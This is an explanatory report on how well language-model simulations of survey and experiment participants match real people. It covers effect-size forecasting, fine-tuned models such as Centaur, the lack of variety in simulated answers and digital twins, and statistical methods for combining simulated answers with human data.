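In the vaccination example, the effect was 0.08 SD with a standard error of about 0.045, so the left-hand side is 0.15. A forecast of no effect therefore passes at a margin of 0.20. Passing at that margin doesn't show that a simulation is any better than that forecast. At a margin of 0.10, a forecast of no effect fails, so passing would be stronger evidence for the simulation. The margin must still be above 1.645 × SE, or 0.07, because the human result is uncertain and even a perfect simulation would fail at a smaller one.

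They applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for 156 hypothesised effects in the archive of 70 survey experiments, with a margin of 0.20 SD.

| | Zero passes | Zero fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 |

GPT-4 passed 58 times, and a prediction of zero effect passed 72 times. Most of GPT-4's matches were with human effects so small that predicting no effect would also have worked. The 16 effects in the top right corner are better evidence. A simulation that produced only random noise, regardless of treatment, would be expected to match fewer than two of them, so GPT-4 was clearly responding to the content of the experiments.

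The mean squared error of GPT-4's original predictions was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero. It was 66% lower after Shao and colleagues shrank the predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments. Most of what a user could gain from the simulation therefore depended on having earlier human results to correct it.

Shao and colleagues also ran a pre-registered test of a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about social norms. One had 4,003 American participants, and the treatment group learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The other had 3,361 participants in 11 countries. Claude answered as each participant in both conditions, in separate sessions.

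Claude passed three of four tests on people's intentions to speak about climate change, but a prediction of no effect passed all four. Unlike that prediction, Claude reproduced the information's larger effect on people who had underestimated the norm. Yet on a set of questions about what others believe, its answers moved by only 0.065 SD, compared with 0.351 SD among people. Earlier models usually exaggerated effects, whereas Claude captured less than a fifth of this large one. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this outcome after seeing the data, so it needs checking on other experiments. Even so, it is a reason not to shrink every model's predictions routinely.

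### Training models on human answers

The models so far were general-purpose chatbots, trained to be helpful and correct. Researchers can train such a model further on records of what people actually answered, which is a form of fine-tuning. Each training example contains a description of the person, the material they saw, the question and their answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss on the example is

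loss = −log(probability assigned to the person's actual answer).

If the model gave a person's actual answer a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61, using natural logarithms. At 40%, it is 0.92. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. If 30 of 100 people with the same profile answered yes, the model gets the lowest average loss by giving yes a probability of 30%. Always predicting the most common answer would give a higher average loss. Fine-tuning therefore moves the model towards the human spread of answers, whereas ordinary chatbots' answers tend to vary less than people's.

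In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two open-weight models, which they called SOCRATES, on a collection of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 US experiments. To test the models on new experiments, they trained on 170 studies and held back 40. Their main score was the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the human distribution. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a lower distance is better.

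| | Distance from human distribution | Accuracy on individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Every answer equally likely | 0.203 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance between Qwen's predicted distribution of responses and the real one by 26%, to 13% below GPT-4o's. Giving GPT-4o a few examples narrowed the gap to about 6%. Qwen became less accurate about individuals even as its distributions improved. This can happen because someone who always guesses the middle of the scale will rarely be far from any one person's answer, but will get the distribution badly wrong.

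The gains were much larger when the model had trained on other conditions of the same experiment. A fine-tuned Llama model then reduced the distance by 71% for conditions it had not seen. A team that has tested 20 messages and wants to screen another ten might benefit from this more than a team starting on a new subject.

These scores measure how realistic the answers are in each condition, and Li and Ji's results show why that is not enough. In the vaccination example, the message moved the share of yes answers by 4 points, or 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. A remaining distance of 0.151 is almost four times that, and the distances don't show whether such errors cancel between conditions. Chiron, the specialised model described earlier, had much smaller errors in effect sizes than general-purpose models, but *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* bases that comparison on only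 25 effects from eight studies.

### Centaur and its critics

The best-known fine-tuned model of this kind is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They froze the original parameters and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which took about five days on a single graphics processor. They computed the loss only on the human choices, so the model was not trained to reproduce the instructions.

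Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and that participant's earlier choices. On people held out of the training data, its average loss was 0.44, meaning it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made. The average loss on the same people was 0.58 (about 56%) for Llama and 0.56 (about 57%) for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. Centaur also did better than Llama on kinds of task missing from its training data, such as logical reasoning.

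Predicting a participant's next choice is easier than simulating a new participant, because a simulation has to build on the model's own earlier choices rather than a human's. For example, if someone choosing between two slot machines stays with the same machine nine times out of ten, the rule "same as last time" will correctly predict 90% of their choices. But if the same rule is used to simulate a player, it will repeat its first choice forever, even after that machine stops paying out.

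Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur at both predicting choices and simulating participants. In one task, the better of two slot machines became the worse one after 50 rounds. The choices Centaur had to match came from a standard learning model, not from people. Centaur predicted them better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less, and in some runs it never switched machines. In a second task, which used human data, people explored more when they had six choices left than when they had one. Centaur's own play didn't show this difference, although the task was in its training data. On a card-sorting test outside the training data, a specialised model did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

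Binz and colleagues had already acknowledged that letting Centaur play alone is a much stronger test than predicting the next choice, and had run it on three tasks. On one of these, the same exploration task, they reported that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. They compared total rewards and an estimated tendency to explore, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how the share of good choices changed with the number of choices remaining. Both findings could be right if Centaur matches people's overall performance but doesn't adjust its play as they do. The adjustment matters more for forecasting experiments, because it is the effect the task was designed to produce. Centaur also failed to reproduce human play in Gao and colleagues' money request game.

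Another criticism is that Centaur relies on patterns in the sequence of choices instead of understanding the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised the possibility, and Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. They replaced the instructions with a command to always answer "J". A model that followed this command would have predicted J every time, but Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the psychologists' models did. When they gave it only the earlier choices, it still outperformed those models on two of the four tasks.

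Centaur did worse in all these versions than with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. A person who watched someone press J ten times in a row might also predict another J without knowing the rules. The test mainly weakens the score as evidence, because if a model can beat specialised models without knowing the task, a good score doesn't show that it could simulate a new one. Namazova and colleagues add that the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit such models to each participant separately.

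Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it specifies no mental mechanisms. Binz and colleagues make the more modest claim that such a model can help researchers develop theories, and they give an example. The dispute matters to psychology but hardly affects forecasting. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts protein structures very well without modelling how proteins fold.

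### Simulation or direct forecasting

The record so far slightly favours direct forecasting when the user needs the size of an effect and has no earlier results to correct the prediction with. GPT-4's simulations of the survey archive had an MSE 10% lower than always predicting zero, or 66% lower after correction. GPT-6 Astra's direct forecasts of the 2026 economics papers had an MSE 47% lower than predicting zero, and needed little rescaling. But GPT-4 is more than three years older than the 2026 models, and the experiments were different, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to the method.

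Direct forecasts could plausibly be better at predicting effect sizes, because a model trained on thousands of papers can draw on the pattern that most messages move people by a few hundredths or tenths of a standard deviation. A simulated participant answers one question at a time, and nothing in the procedure keeps the resulting effect within that range. Direct forecasts were unreliable in Manning, Zhu and Horton's study, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the study judged them against the behaviour of simulated people rather than real ones.

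A proper comparison of direct forecasting and simulation would use one current model, apply both methods to the same unpublished experiments, and score both against the human results. It would also need to correct both sets of predictions using the same earlier experiments. Otherwise direct forecasting could score better merely because simulation exaggerates effects, which can often be fixed by multiplying the simulated effects by a single number.

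## Simulated respondents compared with real ones: too little variety and exaggerated group differences

Simulated experiments exaggerate effects partly because simulated participants resemble one another too closely. Researchers can see this similarity more directly in opinion surveys, where they can ask real people the same questions and compare the spread of answers as well as the average. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, did so with digital twins, each a simulated participant built to reproduce one real person. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

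A chapter of the same Pew report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A model can make both of these seemingly opposite errors by giving the most likely answer for each kind of person too often.

### Differences between groups and within them

The variance of a set of answers splits exactly into two parts:

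total variance = Σ w(m − M)² + Σ w s².

Each sum runs over the groups. A group's share of the population is w, its average answer is m, and the variance of its members' answers is s². M is the average answer for everyone. The first sum measures how far the groups' averages lie from the overall average, and the second measures how much answers vary within each group.

Suppose that, in two groups of equal size, 65% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would get a flu vaccination, but a simulation predicts 95% and 15%. The table also includes a made-up question on a seven-point scale.

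| | Democrats | Republicans | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, people | 65% | 45% | 0.010 | 0.238 | 0.248 |
| Yes/no, simulated | 95% | 15% | 0.160 | 0.088 | 0.248 |
| Scale, people | 4.5 (SD 1.5) | 3.5 (SD 1.5) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Scale, simulated | 5 (SD 0.5) | 3 (SD 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Both simulations get the overall average right, at 55% for the yes/no simulation and 4 for the other. The yes/no simulation also gets the total variance right, because the variance of a yes/no answer depends only on the average. But party accounts for 65% of its variance and only 4% of the variance in the real answers. A health agency that relied on the simulation might give up on Republicans, even though nearly half of them would get vaccinated.

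A model that always gives the most likely answer for a person's party would turn true figures of 65% and 45% into 100% and 0%. If the true figures were 80% and 60%, it would turn both into 100%. Such a model exaggerates the difference between groups when they fall on opposite sides of 50% and erases it when they fall on the same side. Real models are seldom this extreme, but this effect may help explain why studies disagree about whether simulation widens or narrows the gaps between groups.

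### How large the errors are

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health to crime. The models understated group differences on some topics, exaggerated them on others, and rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in people's access to services and other experiences, while exaggerating differences by education, sex and race.

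The models' answers for particular groups were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. If a simulation gets the overall average right but multiplies the true gap between two equally sized groups by k, its error for each group is |k − 1| times half the true gap. Using the overall average for both groups gives an error of half the gap, so the simulation is less accurate whenever k is above 2. In the vaccination example k is 4, and the simulation is off by 30 points for each party, compared with 10 for the overall average. Shrinking the gap would not by itself make a simulation less accurate than the overall average, so the models in Ratto's study must have made some larger error, such as more than doubling a gap, reversing it, or getting the overall level wrong.

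The comparison shows that the demographic details in the prompts added no usable information about how groups differ. It does not offer a practical alternative to simulation, because someone who simulates a survey instead of running it doesn't have the survey's average.

Morris (2025), in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, gave five OpenAI models the demographic and political traits of real people and compared the simulated answers with a poll. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main errors. The simulated figures for Donald Trump's approval and congressional voting intentions were off by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump it reached 15. About 3% of people answered "don't know", which the models almost never did. The small GPT-4o-mini was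 the most accurate, ahead of o3 and GPT-5, so a more capable model does not necessarily give answers closer to those of real people.

Some of the error for small groups comes from sampling in the human poll. If the poll includes 100 people from a group that is evenly split on a question, a perfect simulation of the group would differ from the poll by about 4 points on average. Sampling error in a sample of that size is much too small to explain a difference of 15 points.

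*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports four experiments that copied methods companies use. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so the system may have done well there because similar results were in its training data. Simulation also pulled groups towards an even split, the opposite of Pew's finding, with errors of 10 to 14 points for the parties. A model that makes little use of the profile could explain that pattern, but a tendency to choose the most likely answer cannot.

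Both studies come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. Pew's reputation also depends on interviewing people. Election results provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's survey, and *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, also from Verasight, compared both kinds of poll with the results of 14 races. The simulated polls' estimates of the margin between the two main parties had an RMSE of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for same-day averages of ordinary polls. Fourteen races from one election, which share the same national mood, are too few to show how large the disadvantage usually is.

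### A thousand runs with the same answer

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) reported the lack of variety early, in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology, about 1,000 times each on GPT-3.5. In six of the studies, nearly every run gave the same answer to a central question, which left too little variation to analyse. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model treated matters of taste and opinion as if they had one right answer. On a question about political orientation, 1,026 of 1,030 runs chose the most conservative option. In another study, all 1,040 runs chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50, whether the prize was certain or had a 1% chance of being awarded.

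Even where the answers varied, they sometimes varied so little that the standardised effects became implausibly large. People tend to think an expensive scarf is a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even if the coat costs more. This effect had a Cohen's d of 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. If the model's two averages were as far apart as people's, its answers had only about a twelfth of the human spread.

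Park and colleagues gave the model no profiles in these runs. This makes the result less surprising, because running the same prompt a thousand times is more like asking one person a thousand times than asking a thousand people. The study is strong evidence against using a model without profiles as a sample of people, but it doesn't show how much variety profiles would add.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT a profile of a person's demographic and political characteristics and asked about feelings towards various social and political groups. The results changed with the wording of the prompt and over a three-month period. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that reordering the details of a profile could move the overall results by ten points or more.

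### Why the answers are too alike

Learning to predict text and fine-tuning on human answers both reward a model for matching the spread of what people write, so the common explanation that training favours the likeliest answer does not apply to all training. The narrower range of simulated answers must come from somewhere else, or from a difference between what people write and what they would tick on a questionnaire.

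Part of it can come from a low temperature, which reduced the variation in answers in Saynova and Hansson's simulations. The model gives each candidate word a score z, and at temperature T it chooses word i with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zₖ/T).

At a temperature of 1, the model samples each word from the probabilities it learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it comes closer to always choosing the most likely word. But Park and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and still got near-unanimous answers, so the learned probabilities must have been lopsided.

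Preference tuning is a better explanation for those answers. After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through further training in which people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the standard mathematical version of this training, the ideal outcome for two possible answers is

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β),

where Δ is how much more the training rewards one answer than the other, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If the original model favours one answer by 60% to 40% and Δ/β is 4, the share of that answer rises to almost 99%. The training never has to reward unanimity for this to happen. A slight preference for one answer is enough when β is small.

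The notes in Sleegers's *AI-generated survey data* summarise evidence for this from a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues. They found that text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Park and colleagues tested, could put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. Preference tuning also moved models away from the opinions of moderate, lower-income internet users and towards those of liberal, educated and well-paid people, who resembled the workers providing the feedback. Yet the same version of GPT-3.5 gave its political position as strongly conservative in 1,026 runs, so a unanimous answer to one question is evidently a poor guide to a model's general outlook.

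Profiles with few details could worsen the problem. Millions of people fit the description "woman, 45, Democrat, college degree", and they disagree about most things. A model could reflect this by giving different answers for the same profile, but if it tends to give the most likely answer, nearly all the simulated people with that profile will agree. Almost all the remaining variation then comes from differences between profiles, which makes the groups look further apart than they are. If this were the main cause, adding personal information should largely fix the problem, and experiments with digital twins have tested that.

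The training text may also describe some groups mainly from the outside, for example through articles about how rural voters think rather than through what rural voters write themselves. Such articles tend to dwell on what is distinctive about the group. A 2023 study listed in Sleegers's *Synthetic respondents* found that models turned social groups into caricatures. Kennedy and colleagues found lower accuracy for less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, for whom the usual associations of race and party conflict. Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

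We would expect these findings if a model had learned about such people from text written by others, but they don't establish that it did. These groups may also be harder to predict because their members disagree more, or because the surveys include few of them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on text written by a group and the other on text about it, and none of these studies did so.

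### What it costs a planned experiment

If simulated answers vary too little, a study planned from them can go badly wrong even when the simulation gets the average effect exactly right. Suppose a message raises people's answers by 0.2 on some scale, and the standard deviation of human answers is 1.0, so the standardised effect is 0.2. If a simulation finds the same rise but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the planner will calculate a standardised effect of 0.4.

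For two groups of equal size, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

This gives 392 people per group for a d of 0.2 and 98 for a d of 0.4. The planner recruits 100 people per group and expects 80% power, but the chance of a significant result in the right direction is about 29%. The experiment will probably miss a real effect, even though the simulation estimated it perfectly.

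With 100 people per group, the standard error is 0.14, so only an estimated rise of about 0.28 or more will be significant. Any significant positive result will therefore overstate the true effect by at least 39%.

Sleegers reports a much larger mistake, in which simulated data led to sample sizes about ten times too small. A simulated standard deviation about a third of the human one would be enough to cause an error of this size. In the example, the planner would recruit 39 people per group and have only about 14% power.

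A planner can avoid this error by taking only the raw difference of 0.2 from the simulation and using the standard deviation from an earlier survey of real people. But many simulations also exaggerate the raw difference.

### Attempts to restore variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy. For a yes/no question, it raises the odds to the power 1/T, which moves every probability towards 50%. In the vaccination example, a temperature of 5 would lower the simulated Democrats from 95% to 64%, very close to the true 65%, and raise the Republicans from 15% to 41%, a little below the true 45%. But on a question where the model correctly puts agreement at 97%, the same setting would lower it to 67%. The right temperature therefore varies between questions, and choosing it requires human answers to compare with.

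Raising the temperature also adds the wrong kind of variety. Real people differ for reasons that tend to affect several of their answers, such as distrust of doctors. The randomness added by temperature makes simulated people differ from each other without making any of them more like the person they stand for. Random variation of the right amount would be enough for choosing a sample size, but it wouldn't help a researcher learn which people hold which views.

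Base models, which have not had preference tuning, should avoid the narrowing it causes. Argyle and colleagues used a base model, GPT-3, for their early silicon samples, and its simulated vote shares came within about 6 points of the real ones. But according to Sleegers's summary, Santurkar and colleagues found that every demographic group's opinions were closer to the overall population's than those of any model they tested. A base model may reproduce the variety of opinion on the internet, which differs from that of the public.

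Another approach is to ask the model for the whole distribution, for instance what percentage of Republicans would choose each answer, so that it doesn't have to produce variety one respondent at a time. Meister and colleagues found that distributions stated in words came closer to human answers than the model's own probabilities did. However, the model can still exaggerate differences between groups, and without individual respondents the researcher can't see whether people who gave one answer also gave another. Fine-tuning on human answers keeps the individual respondents, but in the study by Kolluri and colleagues it only partly closed the gap with the human distribution.

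Richer profiles have had more mixed results. In *Simulating Public Opinion*, Miranda and Balbi (2025) used the 2020 American National Election Studies to build profiles with up to 25 details about each person's demographics, political attitudes, and moral and social values. Two fairly small open-weight models then answered ten questions as each person. They predicted individual answers about as accurately as a random forest, a standard statistical method, trained on two-thirds of the human answers. The language models' overall distributions were closer to the real ones than the random forest's were, although the language models had not been trained on the answers.

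That is a good result for models working from profiles alone, but a random forest is a weak standard for judging whether simulated answers vary enough. Researchers usually have it output the most likely answer for each person, so it leaves out minority views for the same reason a language model does. The profiles also included opinions on discrimination and birthright citizenship, which are closely tied to a person's politics. A company that knows only its customers' ages and addresses would probably do worse.

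### Digital twins

Digital twins are simulations of individual people, built from profiles about as detailed as they can be. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used a public dataset in which Americans had answered more than 500 questions over four sessions, taking nearly two and a half hours on average. The questions covered personality, reasoning, economic preferences and many other topics. The researchers put all of each person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then invited the same people back for 19 new pre-registered studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes, from accepting hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation.

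Accuracy here means one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The correlation is computed across people for each outcome, so it measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

| Information the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
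|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 it reached without any information about the person. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic details did not significantly change accuracy. It did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

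The extra answers thus helped somewhat with ranking people, but not with predicting each person's answers. A firm could make some use of the twins to find the customers most likely to buy a product, but not to estimate reliably how many would buy.

The twins' averages were also unreliable, differing from the human averages by 0.35 SD on average. Peng and colleagues compare this to the error from surveying only about ten people. Unlike a small survey's error, though, this one doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

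#### What the twins got wrong

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five distortions. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too alike. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave without any personal information (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252).

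Whether a small spread counts as an error depends on what the twins are for. Much of what people answer is unpredictable, and the best guess for each person leaves that part out. If forecasts have a correlation of r with the answers, the forecasts with the lowest squared error have a standard deviation of only

r × SD of the human answers.

With a correlation of 0.2, the ideal guesses would vary only a fifth as much as people's actual answers. A twin meant to predict one person's answer should therefore stay close to the average, while a set of twins meant to represent a population should vary as much as people do. No single set of answers can do both unless the predictions are nearly perfect. The lack of spread is a defect for the uses companies have in mind, which include market research on whole populations.

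The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers differed from those of twins built from demographics alone by an average of only 0.132 of the scale, which suggests that the model relied heavily on demographics even when it had hundreds of other answers. The full twins were further from the real people, but some of that distance comes from human unpredictability, so the figures somewhat exaggerate the stereotyping. Even so, the hundreds of extra answers clearly improved the twins very little, which is evidence against thin profiles being the main reason for homogeneity.

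The twins were also more accurate for some people than for others, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, in line with Ratto's results, and for those with moderate politics and religious attendance. Moderates may be easier to predict partly because a cautious answer near the middle of the scale is never far from their own.

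The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more inclined than their human counterparts to see people as fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. A company that tested a hiring algorithm on twins would probably underestimate how much real people would object to it.

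Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, even though their prompts contained the person's own results on cognitive tests. They also did not show the compromise effect, in which people shift towards a middle option when a more extreme one is added. They showed a strong default effect (people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected) in a classic version of the experiment, but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the classic result from its training data, which would make this another case of contamination.

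Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the original dataset. None was better overall than plain GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero, which raised the correlation to 0.232. Zero is the least random setting, so this result supports the point that randomness does not bring a twin closer to its person. Twins built on Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, did worse. A summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well, so the length of the profile was not what limited the twins' performance.

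#### Agents built from interviews

An earlier study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested GPT-3.5, had produced much more encouraging numbers. They built agents of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. As Peng and colleagues report, the agents reached a relative accuracy of 85%, calculated as

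relative accuracy = agent's accuracy / the person's accuracy in repeating their own answers.

The adjustment is reasonable because people change their answers when they retake a survey, and no agent should have to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. But dividing by a number below 1 raises every score, including that of a model that knows nothing about the person.

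In the first test of the dataset behind the Funhouse Mirrors twins, twins had an accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%. If people were equally consistent in the 19 later studies, relative accuracy there would be 91% for the full twins, 90% for the model with no personal information and 77% for random answers. The 500 answers would then have closed only about a sixth of the gap between the model with no personal information and the limit set by people's own consistency.

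Those figures can't be assumed to apply to the interview-based agents, which answered different questions from different information. An interview may well reveal things that multiple-choice answers leave out. Peng and colleagues object that the interview data are not public and that some interviews may have covered the same topics as the survey questions. They also point out that Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person. Nearly everyone approves of honesty more than of tax evasion, so an agent can get a high correlation by giving the answers most people would give, even if it can't tell one person from another.

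Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits human participants for studies, have since surveyed a separate sample of 996 Americans on politics and consumer habits and held AI-moderated interviews, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. They simulated the answers with no profile, with demographics, and with demographics plus full interview transcripts. They concluded that such simulations are suitable for exploring a question and getting a sense of direction, but should not replace measurement.

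## Statistical theory: what simulated data can add to human data

Simulated participants can make estimates from real participants more precise, even when they are too unreliable to replace them. Statisticians can combine the two kinds of data in a way that removes the model's bias. The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individual people, which current models do poorly. If the correlation between predicted and actual responses is 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, an unlimited supply of simulated participants makes a survey of 1,000 people as precise as a survey of 1,042.

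### Narrow intervals around the wrong number

As with pooled forecasts, the expected squared error of an average of k simulated answers is

b² + s²/k,

where b is the model's bias and s² is the variance of its answers. Simulating more participants shrinks only the second term, which is also the only one that the usual confidence interval covers.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate this with a question to which 40% of people would answer yes, while the model's answers average 60%. The standard formula then gives roughly these intervals:

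| Simulated answers | Typical 95% interval | Contains the true 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | yes |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | no |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | no |

A reader who treats the last interval as an estimate about people will be more confident and more wrong than a reader who saw only ten answers.

Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of simulated answers. The researcher takes similar questions that people have already answered, simulates answers to each, and finds how many simulated answers the interval can use before it misses the human average too often. For a 95% interval, they allow misses on 2.5% of the questions, not 5%, because the human averages are also estimates. The researcher then uses the same number of simulated answers for the new question. The resulting interval is reliable on average across questions like the earlier ones, but this does not guarantee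 reliability for a question about something new.

This number can also be converted into a rough equivalent sample size. A survey of n people has an expected squared error of s²/n, so a model with bias b is about as accurate as a survey of s²/b² people. On an evenly split yes/no question, a model with a bias of 5 points is about as accurate as a survey of 100 people, and one with a bias of 20 points as a survey of six.

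Model-generated answers can bias an analysis even when most of them are accurate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's yes/no labels were 90% accurate. A regression that used those labels in place of human ones was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen whenever the labelling errors are related to a variable in the analysis, such as a respondent's party.

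### Correcting the predictions with real answers

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use real answers to measure a model's bias and subtract it. Suppose the health agency wants to know what share of adults intend to get vaccinated. It asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults, and 51% say yes. It also simulates each of those 1,000 people, and 61% of the simulated answers are yes, so the model is 10 points too high. Then it simulates 100,000 other adults from the same population and gets 62%. The corrected estimate is

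62 + (51 − 61) = 52%.

In general, with Y for a person's answer and f for the model's prediction of it,

estimate = average of f over the large sample + average of (Y − f) over the human sample.

If the model were 40 points too high for everyone instead of 10, both simulated averages would rise by the same amount and the estimate would still be 52%. Survey statisticians have long called this calculation the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without assuming anything about how the model works.

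The same sum can be written as 51 + (62 − 61). In this form, the estimate starts from the human average, and the predictions only adjust for chance in who was surveyed. Judging by their profiles, the 1,000 people in the survey were one point less willing than adults in general, so the agency adds a point.

Adding the whole point makes sense only if the predictions are good. If they are mostly noise, so is the one-point gap, and the adjustment makes the estimate worse than the human average alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the adjustment a weight, λ:

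estimate = human average + λ × (average of f in the large sample − average of f in the human sample).

If the large sample is so big that its average has almost no random error, the variance of this estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λrσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n,

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the answers and the predictions, and r is the correlation between them across individuals. The variance is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_f, and it is then σ_Y²(1 − r²)/n. An ordinary survey of m people has a variance of σ_Y²/m. Setting the two equal gives

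m = n / (1 − r²).

The table applies this to 1,000 people. The last column shows the original method, which fixes λ at 1, assuming the predictions vary as much as the answers do.

| Correlation r | Worth with the best weight | Worth with full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 1,333 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 1,667 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 5,000 |

Because the formula squares r, weak predictions add almost nothing. At r = 0.2 the confidence interval is 2% narrower than without the model, and at r = 0.7 it is 29% narrower. When the number of simulated participants, N, is limited, r² in the formula becomes r² × N/(n + N). At r = 0.7, 10,000 simulated participants make the 1,000 people as informative as about 1,800, so simulating more than ten participants per real person adds little.

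The r in this formula measures how well the model predicts differences between people, such as which of two will answer yes. It is easy to confuse with the much higher correlations reported for experiments. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 in the survey archive measures how well it predicted the average effects of different treatments, so putting 0.85 into the formula would greatly overstate the gain.

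People's inconsistency from one survey to the next also limits r, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* points out. If a person's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.6, a model that predicted everyone's settled view exactly would reach r = √0.6, or 0.77. The 1,000 people would then be as informative as 2,500, and a better model could not raise that number much further.

### What the correction assumes

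The human sample must be a random draw from the population that the simulated participants represent, or the researcher must know how to reweight it. Suppose a model's estimates are 10 points too high for people who join online panels but only 4 points too high for everyone else. An agency that surveys a panel will subtract 10 points from the estimate for the whole population, which makes it too low. An unrepresentative panel can also bias a survey without simulated participants, but the corrected estimate has a narrower interval, which makes it look more trustworthy.

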